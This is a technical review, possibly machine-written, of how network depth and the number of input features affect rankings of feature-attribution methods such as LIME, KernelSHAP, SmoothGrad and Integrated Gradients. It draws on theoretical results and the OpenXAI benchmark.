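In the worst case, every layer multiplies the number of pieces. Take T(x) = 2·ReLU(x) − 4·ReLU(x − ½), which rises from 0 to 1 and falls back to 0 as x goes from 0 to 1. Applying T to its own output gives two teeth instead of one. After L such layers, with two units each, the function is a sawtooth with 2ᴸ pieces and slopes of ±2ᴸ. But when Hanin and Rolnick (2019), in *Complexity of Linear Regions in Deep Networks*, added a little random noise to the weights of a similar network, most of the teeth disappeared.

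They also proved that in a network with random initial weights, the average number of pieces along a line grows in proportion to the total number of units. By this measure, eight layers of 32 units are no rougher than two layers of 128. In networks they trained on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, the count dipped early in training and then recovered, staying close to its initial value throughout. The average distance from an input to the nearest boundary, multiplied by the number of units, stayed between about 0.4 and 1.5.

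If that range held for OpenXAI's networks, which have 200 hidden units, the nearest boundary would typically be 0.002 to 0.0075 away. This is only a rough guide, since digit images and table rows have different scales. The benchmark's stability tests move a row by about 0.00001, so most rows would stay on the same linear piece and their raw-score gradients would not change. The tests could therefore miss the roughness that depth adds.

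### Shattered gradients

Depth can also make gradients at nearby inputs differ more without adding linear pieces. In *The Shattered Gradients Problem*, Balduzzi, Frean and colleagues (2017) plotted the gradient at 256 evenly spaced inputs for untrained networks with one input, one output and 200 ReLU units per hidden layer. With one hidden layer, the plot looked like a random walk. Moving along the input axis switches on one unit after another, and each adds a small weight to the gradient, so neighbouring inputs have similar gradients. With 24 layers, the plot looked like white noise.

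The explanation lies in the paths through the network. A path takes one unit from each layer, and it contributes the product of its weights to the gradient if all its units are on. When the weights are random with mean zero, different paths are uncorrelated. The correlation between the gradients at two inputs is then the share of active paths that the inputs have in common. Balduzzi and colleagues assume that each input switches on half the units in every layer, and that a quarter are on for both. Half of one input's active units are then also active for the other, and over L layers

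correlation = (½)ᴸ.

If each layer halves the gradient, two layers reduce it to 0.25 of its original size and eight reduce it to 0.004. With the standard initialisation for ReLU networks, the typical size of the gradient does not change with depth.

The formula describes typical pairs of inputs, which are much further apart than the pairs in a stability test. If two close rows shared 95 per cent of their active units in every layer, the same calculation would give 0.90 for two layers and 0.66 for eight. The assumption about shared units also depends on batch normalisation, which rescales each unit's input using its mean and spread over a batch of rows. Balduzzi and colleagues found that, without it, inputs share more and more active units in later layers. By layer 50, units were on for every input or for none, and a unit that is always on is linear. The gradients of a plain MLP without batch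 normalisation should therefore shatter more slowly than (½)ᴸ.

Residual networks have skip connections, which add a block's input to its output and so create paths around its ReLU units. In these networks, the correlation falls as (¾)ᴸ without batch normalisation but only as about 1/(β√L) with it, where β scales each block's output before the addition. For 100 layers, Balduzzi and colleagues predict a correlation of 0.7 when β = 0.1 and 0.1 when β = 1, while a plain network of that depth has practically none.

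These formulas all apply to untrained networks, whereas benchmarks test explanations of trained ones. Balduzzi and colleagues expected training to reduce shattering but did not prove it. Their result describes the effect of depth in networks with random weights, so it does not predict the correlation in a trained MLP.

### The Lipschitz constant

The Lipschitz constant describes the size of gradients. It is the smallest number C for which

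|f(x) − f(x′)| ≤ C · ‖x − x′‖ for every pair of inputs.

*On the Spectral Bias of Neural Networks* (2018) notes that, for a ReLU network, C is the length of the longest gradient on any linear piece. Two gradients of length C or less differ by at most 2C, so a small C limits how much a Vanilla Gradients explanation can change between inputs.

Computing C exactly is intractable for large networks, but an upper bound is easy. A weight matrix W stretches a vector by at most its spectral norm ‖W‖, and ReLU never moves two values further apart. Therefore

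C ≤ ‖w‖ · ‖W⁽ᴸ⁾‖ · … · ‖W⁽¹⁾‖.

If the norms are above 1, the bound grows exponentially with depth, but the function itself need not change. Take f(x) = x, which one hidden layer can compute as ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x). Its two weight matrices both have norm √2, so the bound is 2, although the true constant is 1. Now insert further hidden layers with the matrix

W = [ 1 −1 ; −1 1 ], which has norm 2.

The first unit of each new layer receives ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x) = x and the second receives −x, so the layer passes on the same pair of values it received. With L hidden layers, the bound is 2ᴸ, or 256 for eight layers, while the function is still f(x) = x. The next ReLU removes any distance that W adds between two inputs, but the product includes only the stretching. According to *Improved Scalable Lipschitz Bounds for Deep Neural Networks* (2025), the general weakness of the bound is that it doesn't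 account for the slope of ReLU always being between 0 and 1.

The gap can be very large. Khromov and Singh (2023), in *Some Fundamental Aspects about Lipschitz Continuity of Neural Networks*, calculated a bound of 389 for a small trained network with two features, while the longest gradient they found at a million sampled points was 144. For a 50-layer image classifier, the bound exceeded the longest gradient they found by about 40 orders of magnitude. Yet the product is still commonly used, and *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (2026), a review, derives it as a basic result.

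Untrained networks also show how misleading an exponential bound can be. *Optimal estimates for the ℓ^p-Lipschitz constants of deep random ReLU neural networks* (Dirksen, Finke and colleagues, 2025) proves that in very wide random networks without biases, the true Lipschitz constant grows with depth L only as √ln(eL). Going from two layers to eight raises that factor by 35 per cent. With random biases, the paper's upper bound grows roughly as √L. However, the result without biases requires a width of the order of d·L⁶·ln(eL), which is about 16 million units per layer for 20 features and eight layers, so it is weak evidence about an MLP with 100 units per layer.

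### Gradients after training

Training can reverse the effect of depth on the size of gradients. Khromov and Singh trained MLPs with one to five hidden layers of 64 units on MNIST1D, which has 40 features and 4,000 training rows, about the size of many tabular datasets. Before training, gradients shrank with each layer added after the second. After training, the maximum gradient size on the training rows grew roughly as depth to the power of 2.03, and the average size as depth to the power of 1.19. By these fits, going from two layers to five multiplies the maximum by about 6 and the average by about 3.

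The gap between those two factors matters more to a ranking than the growth itself. Tripling every output of a network triples every gradient but leaves the order of the features unchanged. Some of the growth may be harmless in this way, because the usual classifier loss keeps falling as the scores get larger, even after the network classifies every training row correctly. But if the longest gradient grows faster than the average, gradients must also differ more from row to row.

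Gradients can also shrink during training. Patel and Montúfar (2024), in *On the Local Complexity of Linear Regions in Deep ReLU Networks*, trained a four-layer MLP with 200 units per layer on 1,000 digit images. Late in training, both the density of boundaries near the data and the average gradient dropped. The initial weights were twice the usual size, which may have left more roughness for training to remove. On other data, they saw more complicated behaviour.

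These experiments measured the size of gradients and the density of pieces. None compared the correlation between gradients at nearby inputs in trained MLPs of different depths, so how much shattering remains after training on tabular data is still unknown.

### What roughness does to each explainer

The sawtooth shows how the explainers would respond if a deeper network did learn a rougher function. Let T_L be the sawtooth with L hidden layers, and add a second feature with a constant slope:

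f(x₁, x₂) = T_L(x₁) + 3x₂, at the input (⅓, 0.1) with baseline (0, 0).

Since T(⅓) = ⅔ and T(⅔) = ⅔, the output is 0.97 at every depth. Only the surroundings of the input change.

| Explainer | One hidden layer | Three hidden layers |
|---|---|---|
| Vanilla Gradients | (2, 3) | (8, 3) |
| SmoothGrad and C-LIME, noise 0.1 | (1.81, 3) | (0.38, 3) |
| Gradient × Input | (0.67, 0.30) | (2.67, 0.30) |
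| Integrated Gradients, DeepLIFT, Shapley values, LIME with features switched off | (0.67, 0.30) | (0.67, 0.30) |

This is enough to reorder the explainers. Suppose a benchmark computes the prediction gap (PGI) on the output, with k = 1 and noise of 0.01. With one hidden layer, Vanilla Gradients and SmoothGrad both rank x₂ highest and score 0.024, while Integrated Gradients ranks x₁ highest and scores 0.016. With three hidden layers, Vanilla Gradients and Integrated Gradients both rank x₁ highest and score 0.064, while SmoothGrad still ranks x₂ highest and scores 0.024. SmoothGrad therefore falls from joint first to last, and Integrated Gradients rises from last to joint first even though its attribution has not changed.

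Vanilla Gradients is the most sensitive to roughness because it uses the slope of a single piece. If x₁ moves from ⅓ to 0.4, the method's score for x₁ stays at 2 with one hidden layer but changes from 8 to −8 with three. Gradient × Input has the same weakness, and with three layers its score for x₁ is four times what the feature contributes.

SmoothGrad's result depends on how large the noise is relative to the pieces. If the noise rarely crosses a boundary between pieces, SmoothGrad behaves like Vanilla Gradients. If it crosses many, steep slopes in opposite directions cancel, which makes the expected attribution more stable but hides the local slope. The sampled gradients also vary more. With 50 samples, the standard error of the score for x₁ rises from 0.12 with one hidden layer to 1.13 with three, which is larger than the score itself.

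C-LIME fits one line across the same neighbourhood. Its sampling error grows less in this example, to about 0.4, because it samples the sawtooth's outputs, which stay between 0 and 1 however steep the slopes are. With a deeper network, the two methods could therefore score differently in a test that repeats each explanation, even though they agree in expectation. Standard tabular LIME has another source of instability, because it sorts features into bins whose edges don't depend on the network's depth. Khan, Hill and colleagues (2024) point out in *Analyzing Explainer Robustness via Probabilistic Lipschitzness of Prediction Functions* that two almost identical rows on either side of a bin edge can get completely different explanations, however smooth the model is.

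Integrated Gradients averages the gradient over all the pieces between the baseline and the input. In the example, the rises and falls cancel and leave the net change, so when x₁ moves to 0.4, its score goes from 0.67 to 0.80 at both depths. Roughness can still cause numerical error, because the sum that approximates the integral needs more points when there are more pieces. Users can detect this error by checking whether the scores add up to f(x) − f(x′). For a model with a single smooth unit, *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps* (2026) shows that the unit's curvature and the size of its weights limit how much Vanilla Gradients can change between nearby inputs. For Integrated Gradients, the limit also depends on how far the input is from the baseline.

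Exact Shapley values with a single baseline depend only on the network's outputs for the 2ᵈ combinations of present and absent features. The formula doesn't use the number of layers or the gradients between those points, so a deeper network can change the values only by changing those outputs. Khan and colleagues proved that the function's Lipschitz constant limits how much SHAP values can differ between nearby rows. KernelSHAP also uses only outputs, but it adds sampling error.

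The example has no interactions between features, which is why so many explainers agree in its last row. If a deeper network learns more interactions, Integrated Gradients and Shapley values can diverge, as they did for ReLU(x₁ + 2x₂ − 1). DeepLIFT can also diverge because it is the only explainer here that depends on the layers themselves. It passes scores back layer by layer, and Sundararajan and colleagues showed that it can give different attributions for two networks that compute the same function.

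### What can cancel the effect of depth

A single hidden layer with eight units can reproduce the three-layer sawtooth exactly between 0 and 1. All the explainers except DeepLIFT must then give this shallow network the attributions in the right-hand column. Adding layers also doesn't necessarily change the gradient. The network for f(x) = x has the same gradient with one hidden layer as with eight.

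A network's smoothness can change while its depth stays fixed. Khan and colleagues trained the same four-layer MLP with a strong limit, a weak limit or no limit on the norm of each layer. SHAP and two other explainers that remove features gave more similar explanations for nearby rows when the limit was stronger. A deep network may well be smoother than a shallow one if a team regularises it more heavily.

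Ordinary training choices have similar effects. In Khromov and Singh's experiments on a 20-layer residual network, more weight decay (a penalty on large weights) and more dropout (switching off random units during training) shortened the longest gradient. Patel and Montúfar found that weight decay usually lowers the density of pieces too. In an MLP with one hidden layer, Khromov and Singh found much longer gradients after training with Adam than with plain stochastic gradient descent. Poschl (2025), in *The Curvature Rate λ*, tracked how sharply a network's output curves as the input changes. This curvature shifts during training, and a penalty can reduce it with little effect on accuracy.

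Width can also offset the effect of depth. Khromov and Singh found that widening a network tends to shorten its longest gradient once the network has more parameters than there are training examples. *The Price of Robustness* (2026) reports that, among MLPs with four or eight layers and 128 to 2,048 units per layer, wider networks generally kept the same predicted class under larger changes of input. The exception was narrow eight-layer networks on MNIST, whose stability fell as width increased, probably because training lasted longer for some widths than for others. The paper measured the stability of predictions, so its results are only indirect evidence about gradients.

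A real difference in smoothness between two networks may not show up with every explainer. *Explanation Stability Is a Property of the Model Method Pair* (2026) compares image classifiers using two gradient-based heat-map methods. Under LayerCAM, InceptionV3 had more stable explanations than DenseNet201, with an average overlap of 0.777 against 0.699, but under Grad-CAM++, DenseNet201 was more stable. The two networks differ in much more than depth, so this comparison cannot show that the number of layers caused the reversal.

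## Why might more input features reorder the explainers?

Depth affects most explainers only by changing the function the network learns, but the number of features can also affect the explaining procedure itself. With more features, LIME samples a larger space and KernelSHAP chooses from more subsets, while a gradient still takes one pass through the network. Explainers that rely on sampling are therefore the most likely to fall in a ranking as a dataset gains features. How far they fall depends on their settings and the kind of features added.

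### Distances in LIME

Suppose LIME perturbs a row by adding independent Gaussian noise of scale σ to each of its d features. The squared distance between the row and a perturbed copy is a sum of d squared noise terms, with mean σ²d and standard deviation σ²√(2d). The standard deviation divided by the mean is √(2/d), which is 0.53 for 7 features, 0.18 for 60 and 0.03 for 1,776. With 1,776 features, almost all the copies are about equally far from the original row.

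LIME turns these distances into weights that depend on the kernel width, written ν here because σ is the scale of the noise. *Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME* (Garreau and von Luxburg, 2020) uses the weight exp(−D²/(2ν²)) and gives the default width as √(0.75d). However, *Explaining the Explainer* (Garreau and von Luxburg, 2020) gives the default as 0.75d, and Gaudel and colleagues give it as 0.75 for any number of features.

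The difference matters a lot. The table compares a width that grows with √d to a fixed width of 1, with noise of scale 1 in both cases. The squared distance is one standard deviation below the mean for a "near" copy and one above it for a "far" copy.

| | 7 features | 60 features | 1,776 features |
|---|---|---|---|
| ν = √(0.75d): near weight ÷ far weight | 2.0 | 1.3 | 1.05 |
| ν = √(0.75d): average weight | 0.54 | 0.52 | 0.51 |
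| ν = 1: near weight ÷ far weight | 42 | 57,000 | 10²⁶ |
| ν = 1: average weight | 0.09 | 9 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 5 × 10⁻²⁶⁸ |

As d increases, the weights become nearly equal if the width grows too. If the width is fixed, they become very unequal because the absolute spread of the squared distances grows even as the relative spread shrinks, so a few of the nearest copies determine the fit.

Both choices of ν have a drawback. A Gaussian density times a Gaussian weight is another Gaussian, so the weighted fit behaves as if LIME had drawn its copies with noise variance σ²ν²/(σ² + ν²) and weighted them equally. With ν = 1, this variance is 0.5 for any number of features, so the neighbourhood keeps its size, but nearly all the samples get too little weight to matter. With ν = √(0.75d), the variance rises from 0.84 at 7 features to 0.98 at 60. Nearly all the samples then count, but the kernel barely affects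 the fit, so LIME is effectively C-LIME, which matches SmoothGrad in expectation.

The width can also determine whether a feature appears in the explanation. In *Explaining the Explainer*, Garreau and von Luxburg applied LIME to the function 10x₁ − 10x₂ on data with 10 features, using binned features and Euclidean distances. At a width of 1, the coefficients of x₁ and x₂ were about 11.4 and −4.1. At a width of 0.53, the coefficient of x₂ vanished, although the function depends equally on both features.

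### Bins, penalties and the loss of locality

The default tabular version of LIME measures distance differently. It divides each continuous feature into four bins at the quartiles. To make a copy, it picks a random bin for each feature and draws a value from that bin. The linear model receives only a one for each feature where the copy is in the same bin as the original row, and a zero for each feature where it isn't. The squared distance is the number of zeros.

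At a width of √(0.75d), leaving one bin lowers a copy's weight by 9 per cent with 7 features, 1 per cent with 60 and 0.04 per cent with 1,776. Garreau and von Luxburg worked out what LIME computes when this penalty disappears. With many samples, their formula for the coefficient of feature j reduces to

βⱼ = (average output with feature j in the row's own bin) − (average output with feature j in any other bin),

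while all the other features range over all their bins. Two rows that share a bin for feature j then get the same score for it, even if they differ in everything else. That is close to a global explanation. It puts LIME at a disadvantage on a metric such as PGI with small noise, which rewards local slopes, if the function is far from linear.

For a linear function, the coefficient is the feature's weight times the gap between the average value in the row's bin and the average over the other bins. So the default version measures a contribution, but the choice of bins can erase it. Garreau and von Luxburg explained a linear function of 10 uniformly distributed features at a central point. Changing from four bins to five brought every coefficient close to zero, because the point now fell in the middle bin, where the average value nearly equaled the average over the other bins.

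Bins also affect stability as the number of features grows. If features are spread uniformly between 0 and 1 and each moves by 0.01, any one feature has a 3 per cent chance of crossing one of its three inner bin edges. The chance that at least one feature does so is 19 per cent with 7 features and 84 per cent with 60. When the weights are nearly equal, each crossing mainly changes that feature's own score, which is one entry in a long list.

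Regularisation usually has little effect, but the width can change that. Garreau and von Luxburg describe a default ridge penalty (a penalty on squared coefficients) with strength 1. With 5,000 copies it made no visible difference, and the coefficients shrank only when they raised the strength to 1,000. But the penalty's effect depends on its strength relative to the total weight of the copies. In the unbinned version with ν = 1 and 60 features, 5,000 copies have an expected total weight of about 0.000005, so even the default penalty pushes every coefficient towards zero.

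A limit on the number of features in the explanation has a more direct effect. Gaudel and colleagues give the default limit as six. At that setting, at least one feature scores zero when there are 7, and at least 54 do when there are 60. This helps LIME if the features that score zero are irrelevant. Otherwise, with 60 features, it leaves most of the ranking tied, which would show up in a rank correlation but not in a top-3 overlap.

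### Subsets in KernelSHAP

An exact Shapley value depends on all 2ᵈ subsets of the d features. With 7 features there are 128 subsets, so a budget of 500 subsets covers them all. With 20 features there are 1,048,576, and 500 is less than 0.05 per cent of them. With 60 there are more than 10¹⁸.

Even for 7 features, the result is exact only if the software lists the subsets systematically. If it draws them independently with KernelSHAP's weights, 500 draws miss about 14 of the 126 subsets that are neither empty nor full.

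The figure of 0.05 per cent overstates the problem because the error, as in an opinion poll, depends mainly on the number of draws and on how much the quantity varies, and hardly at all on the share of the population sampled. Mayer and Wüthrich (2025) note in *Shapley Values* that if every feature adds a fixed amount regardless of the others, the regression is exact as soon as the sampled subsets determine all the coefficients. For other functions, they derived the distribution of the error, and in an example with four features this distribution was already accurate at 256 draws.

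What creates the error is the part of the output that no sum of separate feature effects can reproduce. Let s be the typical size of that part, and assume that it is about the same for all subsets. The standard error of each score after n draws is then roughly

s · √( 2H(1 − 1/d) / n ), where H = 1 + ½ + … + 1/(d − 1).

H grows only logarithmically with d. The scores can shrink much faster as d increases, because they always add up to f(x) − f(x′). The table uses a total score of 1, s = 0.1 and 500 independent draws.

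| | 7 features | 20 features | 60 features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard error of a score | 0.009 | 0.012 | 0.014 |
| Average score | 0.143 | 0.050 | 0.017 |
| Error as a share of the average score | 6% | 23% | 81% |

As the number of features rises from 7 to 60, the error grows by about half, while the average score falls by a factor of almost nine. KernelSHAP would then do worse on rank correlation and agree less across repeated runs, but gradients would not. If only five of the 60 features mattered, though, their scores would stay large and the top of the ranking would remain stable.

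More draws reduce this error slowly. Covert and Lee (2020), in *Improving KernelSHAP*, explained a prediction on census data 250 times and found that nearly all the error was random variation rather than bias. The variance was inversely proportional to the number of draws, so halving the standard error takes four times as many. They suggest stopping when the largest standard error is a small share, such as 1 per cent, of the gap between the highest and lowest scores. With a fixed budget, sampling stops whether or not the error is that small. *SHAP@k* (2023) reports that KernelSHAP needed between 6,883 and 221,114 model evaluations to identify the top features on four credit-related datasets. Its stopping rule was deliberately strict, so 500 evaluations may often find the right features, but without the same assurance.

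### When samples are fewer than features

KernelSHAP fits d − 1 free scores, since the last one follows from the total. With fewer than d − 1 different subsets, infinitely many attributions fit the sampled outputs equally well. At 1,776 features, 500 draws leave at least 1,275 dimensions of the solution undetermined. The software then chooses among the solutions by some other rule, such as a penalty that favours zeros, and the ranking partly reflects that rule. Draws may also repeat each other, and Mayer and Wüthrich point out that for any number of independent draws there is some chance that the solution is not unique.

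With paired sampling, whenever KernelSHAP draws a subset, it also queries the complement, which contains the features that the subset leaves out. This gets more out of each draw, as the earlier function ReLU(x₁ + 2x₂ − 1) shows. Its output was 0 with neither feature present, 2 with x₁ alone, 1 with x₂ alone and 4 with both. If KernelSHAP samples only {x₁}, it returns the scores (2, 2), and if it samples only {x₂}, it returns (3, 1). Sampling both gives (2.5, 1.5), the exact Shapley values. The two errors cancel because each subset lacks the same interaction between x₁ and x₂.

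Mayer and Wüthrich proved that this cancellation is complete for any number of features if no interaction involves more than two. With d features, this requires d − 1 linearly independent subsets and their complements, or 38 queries for 20 features and 118 for 60. A budget of 500 queries is enough for up to 251 features, but 1,776 features need 3,550. Some sampling error remains if the network has learned interactions among three or more features.

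The gain from paired sampling varies. Covert and Lee found that ordinary KernelSHAP needed 7 to 14 times as many samples as the paired version to reach the same accuracy on three tabular datasets with tree-based models, but only 2.5 times as many on 100 genes with logistic regression. Both the model and the number of features changed, so we cannot attribute the smaller gain to either one. None of these models was a neural network.

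### Gradients and noise

The last step in computing a gradient multiplies by the first layer's weight matrix, which gives the derivatives for all the features at once. More features make that matrix wider but don't require more passes through the network. SmoothGrad with 50 noisy copies needs 50 passes whether the data has 7 features or 1,776.

SmoothGrad and C-LIME agree in expectation, but more features affect them differently. With d features, SmoothGrad gets d derivatives from each perturbed copy of the input, while C-LIME gets one output per copy and must estimate d slopes from all the outputs together. For a fixed error in the linear fit, the variance of each slope is proportional to 1/(n − d − 2), where n is the number of copies. With 5,000 copies, the variance is 1.55 times as high for 1,776 features as for very few. With 1,000 copies and 1,776 features, the fit has no unique solution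 without a penalty.

Gradients can be noisy even though they take little compute. A network starts with random weights on every feature, and training may not bring the weights on irrelevant features to exactly zero. A finite dataset may also contain accidental patterns that link an irrelevant feature to the label. Suppose the derivatives of irrelevant features are independent and normally distributed around zero, and one relevant feature has a derivative of twice their standard deviation. The chance that at least one irrelevant feature outranks the relevant one in magnitude is 13 per cent with 3 irrelevant features and 93 per cent with 56.

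This noise affects metrics differently from sampling error. The network responds to those features, so Vanilla Gradients describes it correctly and returns the same attributions on every run. The explainer would score lower when compared with the rule that generated the labels, but not on PGI or on consistency across repeated runs. Sampling error in LIME or KernelSHAP can lower the score on all three.

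### A stability bound that grows with the number of features

The guarantee that Khan and colleagues proved for exact SHAP values depends on the number of features as well as on the network's smoothness. Suppose that, for at least a share 1 − α of pairs of rows within distance r, the outputs differ by at most L times the distance between the rows. (L is a Lipschitz constant that need not hold for every pair.) Then, for at least a share 1 − β of such pairs, the attributions differ by at most λ times the distance, where

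λ = 2 · d^(1/p) · L

and p says which norm measures distance. The share β can be larger than α, because SHAP also queries rows with missing features, where the model may be less smooth.

The proof bounds the change in each feature's score separately. A Shapley value is an average of differences between two outputs. Each output changes by at most L times the distance, so each score changes by at most 2L times the distance. The factor d^(1/p) comes from assuming that all d scores change by that maximum at once. With the usual Euclidean distance (p = 2), λ is 4L for 4 features, 8.9L for 20 and 15.5L for 60.

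A bound of this kind gives the worst case for SHAP's instability, and the actual instability may move in the opposite direction as features are added. For example, the linear function f = (x₁ + … + x_d)/√d has a gradient of length 1 for every d, so L = 1. With a zero baseline, each Shapley value is xᵢ/√d, so the attribution changes by exactly 1/√d times as much as the row, a ratio that shrinks as d grows.

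| | 4 features | 20 features | 60 features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Upper bound λ | 4.0 | 8.9 | 15.5 |
| Actual change ÷ change in the row | 0.50 | 0.22 | 0.13 |

The bound almost quadruples while the explanations become more stable. A lower bound also doesn't mean a more stable explainer. Khan and colleagues obtained half the SHAP bound for RISE, which scores a feature by the average output over random subsets that include it. But in their experiments, RISE explained similar rows less consistently than SHAP or CXPlain, a method based on removing single features. The theorem also leaves out KernelSHAP's sampling error, which may be the larger problem when there are many features.

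LIME's guarantee is just as loose. The number of copies that Garreau and von Luxburg require for accurate coefficients grows at least as fast as d⁷, which is 3.4 million times larger for 60 features than for 7. But in their tests with 20 features, 5,000 copies were enough for the average coefficients to match the theory closely.

### Correlated features

Datasets with more features tend to differ in other ways too. In German Credit, for example, encoding turned 20 features into 60. Comparing that dataset with a 7-feature table therefore changes encoding and redundancy along with the number of features, and each of these can separately affect explainers.

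Correlation between features matters because perturbations break it. Tabular LIME samples each feature separately, so its perturbed copies retain "no trace" of the correlations in the training data, as Garreau and von Luxburg put it. If two standardised, normally distributed features have a correlation of 0.9, the difference between them has a standard deviation of 0.45 in the data, so it lies between −0.9 and 0.9 in 95 per cent of real rows. It lies in that range in only 47 per cent of independently sampled copies. With ten such pairs, all ten differences lie in that range in 63 per cent of real rows but only 0.06 per cent of the copies.

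Almost all of LIME's queries would then fall in regions where the network saw no training data. KernelSHAP has the same problem because it also replaces features independently. The problem would not arise with twenty uncorrelated features. Vanilla Gradients avoids it by using only the original row, but SmoothGrad adds independent noise, which also breaks correlations if it is large.

Correlated features also share credit. Suppose a network computes f = x₁ + 0.7x₃, and we add a column x₂ that is an exact copy of x₁. A retrained network may compute 0.5x₁ + 0.5x₂ + 0.7x₃, which gives the same predictions on every real row. Now x₃ has the largest derivative instead of x₁, and also the largest contribution if the features have equal values. A benchmark that still ranks x₁ first would wrongly penalize an explainer for ranking x₃ first.

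### Encoded features

Zero-one columns are an extreme case of correlation, and perturbing them separately can produce impossible rows. Suppose the row has housing type "own" and the baseline row has "rent". If an explainer keeps the row's value in the "own" column but takes the baseline's value in the "rent" column, the applicant both owns and rents. If it does the reverse, the applicant has no housing type. When each column is kept or replaced with equal probability, half of all queries contain one of these combinations. KernelSHAP samples nearly empty and nearly full subsets more often, which reduces the share to 21 per cent with 60 features, but that counts only one categorical variable.

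Treating all the columns of a categorical variable as one feature avoids these combinations. For German Credit, it would also cut the number of features from 60 back to 20 and the number of subsets from 10¹⁸ to about a million.

Encoding the same information in more columns can also change how gradient-based explainers compare on a metric that uses the full ranking. With a zero baseline, Gradient × Input and Integrated Gradients give zero to every column that is 0 in the row, so a ten-level category encoded in ten columns gets nine zero scores and at most one non-zero score. Vanilla Gradients can give all ten columns non-zero scores, because the derivative describes a small change from 0, even if the resulting value could not occur. If the baseline is the training mean, the inactive columns differ from it, and all three explainers can give them non-zero scores.

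### Irrelevant features

If the network ignores a feature, its derivative and exact Shapley value are both zero. Garreau and von Luxburg proved that its score in tabular LIME without a penalty is also zero, apart from sampling noise. Unused features affect LIME's distances and weights, but in the exact formula each one multiplies all the relevant averages by the same constant, which cancels, so for a fixed kernel width, adding them does not change the other features' expected scores. Any reordering must then come from sampling error, from settings that change with the number of features, or from the metric.

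The sampling error depends on how the software estimates Shapley values. KernelSHAP fits all the scores together, so an error caused by one group of features can spread to the rest. PermutationSHAP adds the features one at a time in a random order and records how much the output changes at each step. A feature that the network ignores never changes the output, so its score is exactly zero even after one ordering.

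Mayer and Wüthrich compared PermutationSHAP with paired KernelSHAP on a function of five features, of which the first two interact only with each other. The exact Shapley value of the first feature was −0.8153. PermutationSHAP gave this value with one random feature order and its reverse, while paired KernelSHAP gave −0.8593 after 100 random samples.

PermutationSHAP is not always the better choice, because evaluating one feature order and its reverse takes about 2d queries for d features. 500 queries are enough for 12 of these pairs with 20 features, 4 with 60, and none with 1,776. In a test with 10 interacting features, Mayer and Wüthrich found PermutationSHAP more accurate per sample but paired KernelSHAP more accurate for the same number of queries. Two benchmarks that both list "SHAP" could therefore rank it differently on the same dataset with many features, depending on which estimator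 they use and how many features the network ignores.

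## Does the ranking change when hidden layers are added?

The OpenXAI benchmark provides the most direct evidence. It tests the same explainers on logistic regression, which has no hidden layers, and on an MLP with two. Adding the layers barely changed the faithfulness ranking on seven of eight datasets, but on German Credit it separated explainers that had been tied. The stability ranking changed more often, mostly among the explainers that use random samples. Moving from logistic regression to an MLP also replaces a linear model with a nonlinear one, so the results may not hold when a network goes from two hidden layers to eight.

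### How the benchmark compares the two models

Agarwal and colleagues published OpenXAI in 2022 and later revised it with retrained models, different settings and new stability formulas. The results below come from the revised version unless dated 2022. The revised version's eight datasets cover credit (German Credit, HELOC and Give Me Some Credit), health (Pima Indians Diabetes and Framingham Heart Study), census records (Adult Income) and criminal records (COMPAS), and one is synthetic (SynthGauss).

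For each dataset, the team trained one logistic regression and one MLP with two hidden layers of 100 ReLU units. It trained both for 100 epochs with the Adam optimiser at a learning rate of 0.001, on features scaled from 0 to 1. After five warm-up epochs, the team kept the version of each model with the best test accuracy, as long as it did not predict the majority class too often.

The benchmark then runs six explainers (Vanilla Gradients, Gradient × Input, Integrated Gradients, SmoothGrad, LIME and SHAP) and a baseline that assigns random scores on each model. Integrated Gradients measures a sensitivity here. The noise is 0.1 for the prediction gap (PGI) and 0.00001 for the stability tests.

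Adding hidden layers changed accuracy by 2.5 points or less on six of the eight datasets. On three of those six (German Credit, COMPAS and Give Me Some Credit), the MLP was slightly less accurate than logistic regression. Accuracy rose more on the other two datasets, from 81.8 to 90.3 per cent on the synthetic data and from 69.5 to 77.9 per cent on Pima Diabetes.

### Faithfulness

Vanilla Gradients, SmoothGrad and Integrated Gradients have a rank correlation of 1.000 with the logistic regression coefficients on all eight datasets. LIME's correlations range from 0.876 to 0.995, and SHAP's from −0.053 to 0.868. Using the coefficients as ground truth favours the three gradient-based methods, because the coefficients are sensitivities. Han and colleagues treat recovering a linear model as a "sanity check", but passing it doesn't show that an explainer will do well on a nonlinear model.

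For both models, only PGI (higher is better) and its counterpart PGU (lower is better) are available. The table gives the PGI scores, and explainers whose scores differ by at most 0.002 share a column.

| Dataset | No hidden layers: Vanilla Gradients, SmoothGrad, Integrated Gradients, LIME | No hidden layers: SHAP, Gradient × Input | Two: Vanilla Gradients, SmoothGrad, LIME | Two: Integrated Gradients | Two: Gradient × Input | Two: SHAP | Two: random |
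|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic | 0.096 | 0.086 | 0.116–0.117 | 0.102 | 0.109 | 0.092 | 0.053 |
| German Credit | 0.026 | 0.026 | 0.056–0.057 | 0.053 | 0.065 | 0.063 | 0.030 |
| HELOC | 0.076 | 0.045–0.046 | 0.081–0.082 | 0.079 | 0.046 | 0.044 | 0.042 |
| Adult Income | 0.124–0.126 | 0.062 | 0.230 | 0.233 | 0.071 | 0.068 | 0.069 |
| COMPAS | 0.058 | 0.033 | 0.090 | 0.090 | 0.068 | 0.072 | 0.035 |
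| Give Me Some Credit | 0.024 | 0.013 | 0.101–0.102 | 0.102 | 0.063 | 0.053 | 0.026 |
| Pima Diabetes | 0.021 | 0.015 | 0.074 | 0.074 | 0.070 | 0.056 | 0.034 |
| Framingham | 0.042 | 0.029 | 0.088–0.089 | 0.085 | 0.079 | 0.073 | 0.047 |

Under logistic regression, the four explainers that measure sensitivity, including this version of LIME, rank above SHAP and Gradient × Input on every dataset except German Credit. Pairing each of the four with each of the other two on the remaining seven datasets gives 56 pairs. With two hidden layers, 55 of them keep their order. The exception is on the synthetic data, where Gradient × Input overtakes Integrated Gradients.

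PGI scores are higher on the MLP, even for random attributions. On Give Me Some Credit, the random baseline rises from 0.009 to 0.026. The MLP's predicted probabilities evidently change more under the same noise, so a higher PGI doesn't mean that an explainer works better on the MLP, and only the order of explainers within one model is informative.

The gap between the groups can be wide, as it is on HELOC. With the MLP, SHAP scores 0.044, against 0.042 for random attributions and 0.081 for LIME. The standard errors are 0.002 to 0.003, so SHAP is indistinguishable from chance on this metric. The hidden layers did not cause this, because SHAP was already close to the random baseline under logistic regression (0.045 against 0.039). LIME also does better than SHAP on PGU with the MLP (0.082 against 0.106).

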